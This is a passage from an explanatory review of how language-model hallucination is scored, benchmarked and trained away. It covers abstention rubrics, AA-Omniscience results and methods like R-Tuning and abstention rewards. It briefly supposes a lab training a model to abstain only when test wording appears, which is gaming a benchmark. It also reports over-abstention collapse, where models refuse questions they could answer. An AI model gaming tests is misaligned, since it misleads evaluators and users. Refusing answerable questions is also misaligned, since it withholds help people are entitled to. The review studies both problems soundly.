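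Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no place for hedged answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this but argue that three categories are at least better than two. Asking for exact probabilities would be more informative but could produce unnatural replies, and they give the example of a chatbot that says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. Long replies are even harder to score. Kalai and colleagues' framework counts an entire biography as an error if one date is false, and they suggest that counting degrees of hallucination would be more natural.

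Hedging also makes abstentions hard to count. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested small open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with Kalai and colleagues' wording. The models declared an abstention in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies. A language model grader classified another 7.7% of replies as abstentions, although they lacked such a declaration. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions lacked one, so a program that searched the first sentence for set phrases would have counted them as answers. When errors carry a penalty, the choice between these graders can change a model's score considerably.

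### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Open rubrics depend on a model's ability to estimate its chance of being right, compare the estimate with the threshold and act on the result. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model can estimate this chance accurately.

Models did poorly in early tests that told them the scoring rule. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models, now outdated, multiple-choice questions and told them the points for each outcome. In one condition a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so abstaining was always best. The models abstained only 6–42% of the time on the science questions in GPQA. When Wu and colleagues posed the same choice as a pure gamble, with no science question, the models abstained 93–99% of the time. They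 could evidently do the arithmetic, but they seldom applied it while also answering a question.

Models scored better when Wu and colleagues split the task, having them answer first, then estimate their confidence, and then decide in a separate step whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 on GPQA, the average score rose from −3.5 to −1.3, which was still worse than abstaining on every question.

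Penalties have also had little effect on more recent models. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, telling them they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and more than 10% of their answers were wrong. A model that answers everything and errs on 10% of questions averages 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1, so it has little to gain from abstaining. At a penalty of 100 it averages −9.1, and it should abstain unless it is at least 99% sure.

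Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a similar lack of response to penalties from 0.1 to 100. They also asked the models how confident they were, then applied the correct threshold to that confidence to decide whether each model should answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models they list. The models' stated confidence contained useful information that the models had not used when deciding whether to answer.

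Even so, none of the ten scored above zero, the score for abstaining on everything. They were overconfident. GPT-4.1-mini gave an average confidence of 91% on this test, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points. A model this overconfident will answer too often even if it follows the scoring rule perfectly. Open rubrics at least penalize the overconfidence, which accuracy scoring does not.

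In other experiments, models did respond to a stated confidence threshold, though imprecisely. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a four-option test. They gave the models a threshold from 0% to 100%, rather than a penalty from which to work out the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident in an answer, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time.

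Kumaran and colleagues also intervened inside another model, Gemma 3 27B, by strengthening or weakening a pattern of internal activity associated with confidence. Gemma's abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%, depending on the intervention. This is good evidence that confidence helps cause abstention. But the threshold instruction that worked for GPT-4o produced few abstentions in Gemma. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of it, and 13 led Gemma to abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the one that produced the most abstentions.

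Four-option questions that state a threshold are easier for models to act on than questions that state only a penalty, which may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment also saw the threshold. They abstained more as it rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

Payoffs can change how often a model abstains without leading it to maximize its score. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. After each abstention, they asked for its best guess to see whether it would have been right. The model had abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 left this figure almost unchanged at 47%, while raising the reward for abstaining to 40 increased it to 78%.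 With that reward, a model would score highest by always abstaining, but GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

Stating a scoring rule also reminds the model that it may abstain. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a study of engineering problems, notes that this reminder and the payoff have a combined effect. Moon separated them by adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate for 12 versions of four open models on 500 factual questions.

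| Format | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the highest threshold than at the lowest. Moon then told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they didn't have to estimate it, but the threshold still made little difference.

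These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to frontier systems. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability, but their abstentions on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

A benchmark with one severe penalty could reward a model that abstains on nearly everything, so a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model follows the scoring rule. Testing the same questions at several confidence thresholds would expose such a model. A model that follows the rule should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and it should never answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold.

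Open rubrics can still be a useful test when models ignore the penalties, because a useful test should reveal that failure. The case for them as a quick remedy is weaker, since on this evidence adding a penalty to the prompt will not reliably make existing models abstain when they should. The larger effect would have to come from developers selecting or training models to do better on such tests.

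### Questions that state no penalty

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A company can put a threshold in its system prompt, but that helps only if the model follows it and doesn't help people who use the model without that prompt.

A laboratory could also train a model to abstain only when a question mentions scoring, so that it would do well on an open-rubric leaderboard and keep guessing for its users. Moon's small models behaved somewhat like this without such training, abstaining on 24% of questions with a stated threshold of 0.5 and on 4% with no rule. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions with no rule and on 1.5% when told to guess, so a model can be cautious by default and still guess on request.

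An open-rubric score cannot distinguish these two kinds of model. A leaderboard would also need questions that are scored with a penalty for errors but don't include the scoring rule. Its designers would again have to choose a hidden penalty, but only for that part of the test. Even a small penalty would help, since 0.08 points per error was enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini.

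## What happened when leaderboards began to penalize wrong answers

In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis began ranking models by net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Its benchmark, AA-Omniscience, gives every model the same instruction to admit ignorance, so the results show how differently models respond to it. The best net score rose from 5 to 44 in ten months. Most of that rise seems to have come from models answering more questions correctly, and it is hard to show that the ranking led any laboratory to train its models to guess less.

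### The test

The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. One question was which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas case from 1963. Models had to answer without documents or search. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues tested them on models from several laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. They acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 could favor its own family of models.

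The system prompt told each model to give only the answer, or to say if it did not know or needed more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt did not state the size of the penalty or how sure a model should be before answering, so it was only partly an open rubric. Partly correct answers and abstentions earned no points.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point instead of a full point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of zero.

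### Results on version 1

The table tracks three laboratories' results on the first version of the test. Words in brackets give the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the other published numbers.

| Model | Date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 26% | −6* |
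| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Jan 2026 | 43% | 58% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | Apr 2026 | 46%* | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sept 2026 | 67% | 73%* | 43 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | −10* |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86%* | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Sept 2026 | | 92% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Sept 2026 | | 51% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 53% | 88% | 13 |
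| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Apr 2026 | 55%* | 50% | 33 |

When the leaderboard launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy. Haiku got fewer than half as many questions right as GPT-5 but had a better net score, because it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. Despite its low hallucination rate, Haiku still gave many wrong answers because there were so many questions it couldn't answer correctly.

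Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place within days, mainly because it was more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was 14 points above the previous best, but its 88% hallucination rate matched that of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The next Gemini improved in the other way. Its hallucination rate was 38 points lower, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported, and its accuracy hardly changed. Wrong answers fell from about 41% of all questions to 22%. This is the clearest case in the records of a model gaining by abstaining more, and it apparently gave up few right answers to do so. (Equal totals could hide some losses, if the newer model also learned things the older one did not know.)

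OpenAI's models kept guessing for longer. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* noted that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026 but came third on net score. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed even more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had cut the guessing rate from 92% to 51% and raised accuracy by four points. At the high effort setting it scored 44, the best result on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard at the time.

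Anthropic's rates show no steady trend. They fell to 36% with Opus 4.7, but Fable 5.1 then gave wrong answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right. It still scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra because it got two-thirds of all questions right.

From Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader at launch, to Fable 5.1, right answers rose from 36% to 67% and wrong answers fell from about 31% to 24%. Of the 38 points gained, 31 came from more right answers and only 7 from fewer wrong ones.

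Small differences between scores from different dates may not mean anything. Artificial Analysis twice changed the model that grades the answers during 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53% at release to 56% on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in April. The new grader may explain that rise, but it could not plausibly explain a fall of 38 or 41 points in the hallucination rate.

News reports sometimes misdescribe the hallucination rate. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers. That definition can't be correct, because the article lists Gemini 3 Pro with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, and its right and wrong answers would then add up to 142% of the questions.

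### A harder version and a new leader

In October 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis revised its question set. It removed the questions that most models could answer and the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. The new set, version 1.1, has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it, so a difference between a model's scores on the two versions doesn't show that the model changed.

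Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so the model answered 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, or about 57% (12/21). Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

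The model with the highest net score therefore still guesses more than half the time when it lacks the right answer. Someone using it would see few of these guesses, because about seven in eight of the answers it gives are right.

The scoring rule may even reward such guesses. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is sure to get 61 of 100 questions right, has a 60% chance on each of another 30, and cannot answer the last nine. If it answers the 30, it can expect 18 more right answers and 12 wrong ones, which would match Fable 5.2's results. If it abstains on those 30, its hallucination rate drops to zero, but its net score drops from 67 to 61. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the totals whether Fable 5.2's guesses are this good.

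Other recent models vary far more in hallucination rate:

| Model on version 1.1 | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Nov 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Nov 2026 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Oct 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Oct 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Nov 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Oct 2026 | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. The firm's October announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon gives the figures for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort.

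A low rate can also mean that a model attempts very few answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. MiniCPM5-1B, also very small, had the lowest rate in the last months of version 1, at 1%.

Gemini 4 Carbon is different because it also answers many questions correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that its rate was the lowest of any model with at least 45% accuracy. The third-best net score on the leaderboard is 64, from another setting of Fable 5.2, so Carbon's net score can be at most 64 and its accuracy at most about 65%. With accuracy between 45% and 65%, Carbon gives wrong answers to roughly 2% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2.

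Fable 5.2 gives more right answers than Carbon but also far more wrong ones. If Carbon's accuracy is 65%, it is the better choice once a wrong answer does about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If its accuracy is 45%, the harm must be about 3.5 times the good. A lawyer looking up a filing deadline would probably choose Carbon in either case, even though Fable 5.2 tops the ranking.

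### The same instruction, different models

On version 1, Grok 4.20 had a hallucination rate of 17% and GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, though both received the same advice to admit ignorance. On version 1.1, the rates in the table range from 4% to 59%. The instruction was constant, so these differences must come from the models and their settings.

Differences in how often the models guessed could partly reflect which questions they missed. A very accurate model misses only the hardest questions, and those may include some on which it is confidently wrong. This is less of a concern with the two Gemini models, which came from the same laboratory, had nearly the same accuracy and received the same prompt. One guessed on 88% of the questions it missed and the other on 50%. Something Google changed between them either made the instruction more effective or made the model more cautious regardless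 of the instruction. A later section covers training methods that can do this.

AA-Omniscience can't distinguish between those two possibilities because Artificial Analysis doesn't also run the questions without the advice. A model with a rate of 4% might abstain just as often if nobody asked it to. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how much a prompt helps, and the prompt may help some models a lot, as one added line did with Moon's small models. The results support the narrower claim that a company can't predict what a cautious prompt will do without knowing which model it will be used with.

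The effort setting, which the builder usually chooses, may also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. Longer reasoning might lead a model to a candidate answer, which it then gives instead of abstaining. Fable 5.2's calculated rate was about 57% at both high and maximum effort, so the pattern holds for some models at most.

### Who adopted error penalties

Artificial Analysis was not the first to record abstentions separately. OpenAI's SimpleQA did so in 2024, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version from Google, kept its scoring. Their headline measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. With *c* right answers, *m* attempts and *n* questions, it works out as

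F1 = 2*c*/(*m* + *n*).

An extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led with an F1 of 55.6%, would gain from any guess more than about 28% likely to be right. F1 discourages blind guessing, but less strongly than net score, whose threshold is 50%.

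The larger step came in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, a composite score that laboratories and the press follow closely. Rather than using net score, the index currently gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%, so each ten-point cut in the hallucination rate adds half a point to the index. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and on these weights about two of the six came from hallucinating less. Laboratories that want to lead the index therefore have a modest incentive to reduce hallucinations.

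These weights can reward a strong model more for replacing a wrong answer with an abstention than with a right answer. In every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 others. Turning one wrong answer into an abstention would add about 0.24 points to its index score. Turning it into a right answer would add only about 0.21, because that also shrinks the group of missed questions over which the hallucination rate is calculated. For a weaker model such as GPT-5, the right answer would add more than the abstention. The index therefore discourages guessing most strongly in the models that know the most, which seems unintended.

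Some newer tests are stricter about invented content. Artificial Analysis runs a version of legal AI company Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which models draft documents for 120 private tasks. A draft with one material hallucination gets zero, even if it meets every other requirement. In a test on long medical records, a reply fails if it contradicts the record.

Most scoring has changed less. HLE-Diamond, the revised Humanity's Last Exam, has a weight of 10% in the index. Models are asked how confident they are, but Artificial Analysis scores only whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer still scores the same as no answer.

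Laboratories also report such measures. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, mentioned earlier, included a net score, which was slightly lower for Mythos 5.1. Evidently Anthropic tracks this score but did not let a small drop stop the release.

### Whether the ranking caused any improvement

The case that penalizing wrong answers reduced hallucinations rests mainly on timing. When Jackson and colleagues launched their leaderboard, they repeated Kalai and colleagues' argument against grading without a penalty for wrong answers, and published 600 questions to help laboratories build more reliable models. The hallucination rate of Google's models fell sharply within months, and that of OpenAI's models within a year.

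The timing is weaker evidence that developers responded to the ranking than it first appears. OpenAI researchers published the argument for error penalties in September 2025. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after that paper and after the benchmark joined the index, yet both guessed more than GPT-5. Training a new model takes a long time, so a delayed response is possible. But Anthropic's rate rose from 36% to about 73% over the same summer, which a general response to the ranking should not have caused.

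Some models were also fairly cautious before the leaderboard existed. When it launched, Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, had a rate of 51%, lower than many newer models. Its net score was better than those of the larger Kimi K2 models, although it did worse on general tests. Laboratories have other reasons to reduce false answers, including customer complaints, and might have made the same changes without the leaderboard.

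A third possibility is that laboratories trained for the test. Because every question comes with the same advice, a model could learn to abstain when it sees such wording and keep guessing elsewhere. Memorization of the published questions is a smaller worry. They made up only 10% of version 1, and Artificial Analysis dropped them from version 1.1. The firm reports that 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private parts of the new version. This shows that the public questions are representative, but not whether models have since memorized them, because the comparison was made at launch, before anyone could have trained on the newly published questions.

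The ranking has shown buyers the trade-off between knowledge and guessing, which accuracy tables did not. It probably also put more pressure on laboratories. The results don't show that it changed any particular model. Only evidence from inside a laboratory, such as a record of which version it chose and why, could show whether it did.

### Do customers want a model that says "I don't know"?

A laboratory might accept all of this and still let its models guess, because people may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. The launch results are consistent with this objection. One model, almost certainly Haiku judging by its other figures, attempted only 42% of the questions, but every other model attempted at least 65% despite the instruction. A chatbot that declined more than half of the questions it was asked would presumably lose many users.

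Limited evidence against the objection comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. If the objection is right, Arena's voters should favor models that guess confidently. On April 27, 2026, GPT-5.5 at high effort was seventh in Arena's text ranking, and *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories. Opus 4.7's hallucination rate was less than half of GPT-5.5's.

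The comparison is weak because the models also differ in tone, answer length and many other respects. Voters choose their own questions, rarely ask about obscure facts, and may not notice a false answer. But the comparison does show that a model can abstain much more than a rival and still win more votes, so caution doesn't necessarily make a model fail commercially.

Another problem with the objection is that abstaining doesn't have to end the conversation. In most products the model can search for the answer, but it must first recognize that it lacks one. The user then waits longer but gets an answer with a source instead of a refusal. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku, with little knowledge but low hallucination rates, may suit such products particularly well.

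A false answer can cost professional customers more than no answer. Voss reports that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government client for a review that cost about 440,000 Australian dollars and contained invented citations. According to the same article, a Munich court in May 2026 held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, reasoning that the statements were Google's own. If other courts follow, the companies that sell the models will bear part of the cost of guessing.

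The objection probably holds for casual use, where errors do little harm and often go unnoticed, and none of these replies helps much there. A laboratory that trains one model for everybody has to choose whose preferences to follow or let customers choose for themselves. Customers can be given that choice because a model such as GPT-5-mini is cautious by default but guesses when told to.

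## Training models to answer only when they are likely to be right

Adding "I don't know" throughout a pretraining corpus makes a model abstain at random. Post-training can work better, because the developer can first find which questions the model gets wrong, then teach it to abstain on those. In the best-documented experiment, this cut one model's wrong answers from 53% of all questions to 21%, with almost no loss of right answers. In other experiments, models lost as many right answers as wrong ones, or stopped answering altogether.

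### Relabeling the questions a model gets wrong

The older method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training on questions paired with the replies the model should give. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, adapts it to abstention in three steps:

1. Put the training questions to the model and compare its replies with the reference answers.
2. Where the model was wrong, replace the reference answer with "I don't know". Leave the other answers alone.
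3. Fine-tune the model on the relabeled questions.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared this method with several others on two open models. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 replies to each question and relabeled a question only if none of its replies was right. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them without search on CRAG and three similar sets. The table gives the average shares of questions that the models answered rightly and wrongly. They abstained on the rest.

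| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, three outcomes | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

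R-Tuning cut Qwen's wrong answers from 61% of questions to about 11%, but it also eliminated more than half of the model's right answers. Wei and colleagues' statement that such methods reduce accuracy little or not at all holds for their tests with search results in the prompt, but not for these tests.

A weakness of R-Tuning is that its labels are crude and describe the model as it was before training. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, a question the model gets right once in 256 tries keeps its answer as the label, so fine-tuning teaches the model to attempt a question it nearly always gets wrong.

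A newer variant trains models to check their answers, not just to say "I don't know". Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, used fine-tuning examples to teach models to draft an answer, pose and answer a related question, judge whether the two answers agree, and then give a final answer or abstain. Hallucination rates fell by 9.7–53.3%, depending on the model and test, and recall fell by 0.4–5.7%.

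### Why correct answers can teach guessing

Fine-tuning on correct answers made both models worse. Llama's rate of wrong answers rose by 22 percentage points. About 15 of those points came from questions it had previously declined to answer, and the other 7 came from questions it had previously answered correctly.

The usual explanation is that the training answers include facts the model never learned in pretraining. Because the model cannot connect such a fact to anything it knows, it mainly learns from the example to answer unfamiliar questions with specific, confident claims. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and hallucinate more as they learn them. Wei and colleagues think this happened in their experiment. Their results with search fit this explanation, since the retrieved text often contains the answer and the model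 has less need to invent it. With search results in the prompt, fine-tuning raised wrong answers by 5 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen, compared with 22 and 17 without them.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers

Laboratories train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average score across all attempts at the same problem.

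If a right answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, training can make abstention on a given question rarer but never more common. When any attempt in a group of attempts at the question is right, the abstentions score below the group's average and become less likely. When none is right, all attempts score the same and nothing changes. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, this kind of training raised Llama's right answers by 5 points and its wrong ones by 10, and the model stopped abstaining.

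Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar effect in mathematics. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them problems with no answer. One problem asks which number was erased from a run of consecutive integers, but the edited version omits the starting number. The trained model assumed that the run had 18 numbers and answered 37. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards, although the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Refusals fell for all four models.

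The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same pattern across several studies. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that another cause is rewarding only the final answer, which also reinforces unsupported steps that happened to lead to a right one. They penalize those steps individually to correct this.

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems.

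The same model also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But all of their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse factual questions in general would have scored the same.

### What an abstention should earn

A more direct remedy is to give abstention its own reward. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention *r* and a wrong answer −1. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect

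*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

from answering. This is more than *r* when

*p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

With *r* = 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, which is also the threshold for net score. With *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. If the model has a 60% chance of getting a question right, the expected reward for answering is 0.2, so it does better to answer when *r* = 0 and to abstain when *r* = 0.5.

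The group of attempts provides an estimate of *p* during training, so neither the developer nor the model has to make one. With *r* = 0, abstentions score above the group average exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. Training then makes abstention more likely on that question, and makes it less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones. This comparison changes as the model learns more answers, whereas R-Tuning's labels stay fixed.

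### Wrong answers prevented and right answers lost

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four values of *r* on two small models. They trained each model on about 8,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option, and tested it on about 100 others. Each entry gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

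| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model abstained under the first reward, as the formula predicts. A random choice among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a threshold of 25% never favors abstaining.

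The highest reward reduced Qwen's wrong and right answers by 17 points each, so the net score stayed at 38. Jha and colleagues present the drop in wrong answers as a marked reduction in hallucination, but the training was worthwhile only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Granite stopped answering entirely. With so few test questions, differences of several points could be chance, but the overall trend is clear.

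On open-ended mathematics, the reward had no effect on abstention. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there was almost nothing to reinforce. It ended with 66% right, 34% wrong and no abstentions. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning Granite before reinforcement learning, using data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong. They point out that wrong answers had fallen by half from the original model's 54%. Compared with the version that skipped the fine-tuning, however, its share of right answers was 31 points lower, while its share of wrong answers was only 8 points lower.

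Wei and colleagues had much better results with *r* = 0, as the last row of their table shows. Llama gave 33 points fewer wrong answers than it did before training, and 1 point fewer right ones. That 1-point drop understates how many right answers were lost to abstention, because the training also improved the model's answers. The version trained with right-or-wrong rewards shows what the same training could have achieved without abstention. Compared with that version, Llama gave 43 points fewer wrong answers and 6 points fewer right ones, while Qwen gave 58 points fewer wrong answers and 10 points fewer right ones. That is roughly six to eight fewer wrong answers for each right answer lost.

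The type of question is one likely reason for the difference. A model with partial medical knowledge can often rule out some of the four options in a multiple-choice question, so many of its uncertain answers are right. Uncertain answers to open questions about obscure facts are usually wrong. On SimpleQA, about nine in ten of the guesses that GPT-5-mini withheld were wrong. Among the CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the trained Llama abstained on 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly.

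*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve on a fixed abstention reward by adjusting it to each question's difficulty. The ideal reward for abstaining is 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of the model's attempts at that question that are right. Abstaining therefore earns 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds. Answering is worth 2*p* − 1, which exceeds 1 − 2*p* only when *p* is above 50%, so the threshold for answering is the same as before. The adjustment strengthens the incentive to answer questions that are clearly easy and abstain on those that are clearly hard.

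Substituting this reward directly into GRPO weakened the signal from rare right answers, because it raised the group average that the algorithm compares them with. Pan and colleagues therefore left the other scores unchanged and added the adjustment to abstentions afterwards. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 CRAG questions, using about 107 GPU hours per model. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones that have false premises, missing details or unknown answers.

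The gain over Wei and colleagues' fixed reward was small at best. The adjusted version scored better at abstaining on the right questions in 17 of 31 datasets, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the fixed reward. Each result comes from a single training run. An adjustment 0.3 times the size made both measures fall sharply, which suggests that chance differences between runs could be large. Pan and colleagues report accuracy and abstention quality but not the share of wrong answers, so the reduction in false statements is unknown.

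### Models that stop answering

Granite's total abstention on the medical questions is an extreme case of over-abstention. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even when the reward is correct in principle. A model uses much of the same network to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer any question, easy or hard. Once it almost never answers, it produces too few right answers to reverse the trend. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the corrective effect of the usual form of this penalty weakens at the same rate.

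They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of attempting 500 held-out questions that it could answer well fell from 100% to less than 1%. When they forced it to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. Removing the rewards for the hard questions prevented this drop in all three repetitions.

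A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000. A developer could easily miss the collapse, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress on the training curve. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues' models avoided this because they may not have lost points by answering every question in their training data.

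In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained with the same rewards failed in opposite ways. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and expressing uncertainty earned a fixed value between 0 and 1. Qwen3 8B, which solved most of the mathematics problems, hardly ever abstained, while Llama 3.1 8B, which failed most of them, abstained on nearly all of them when the reward for expressing uncertainty was 0.5 or more.

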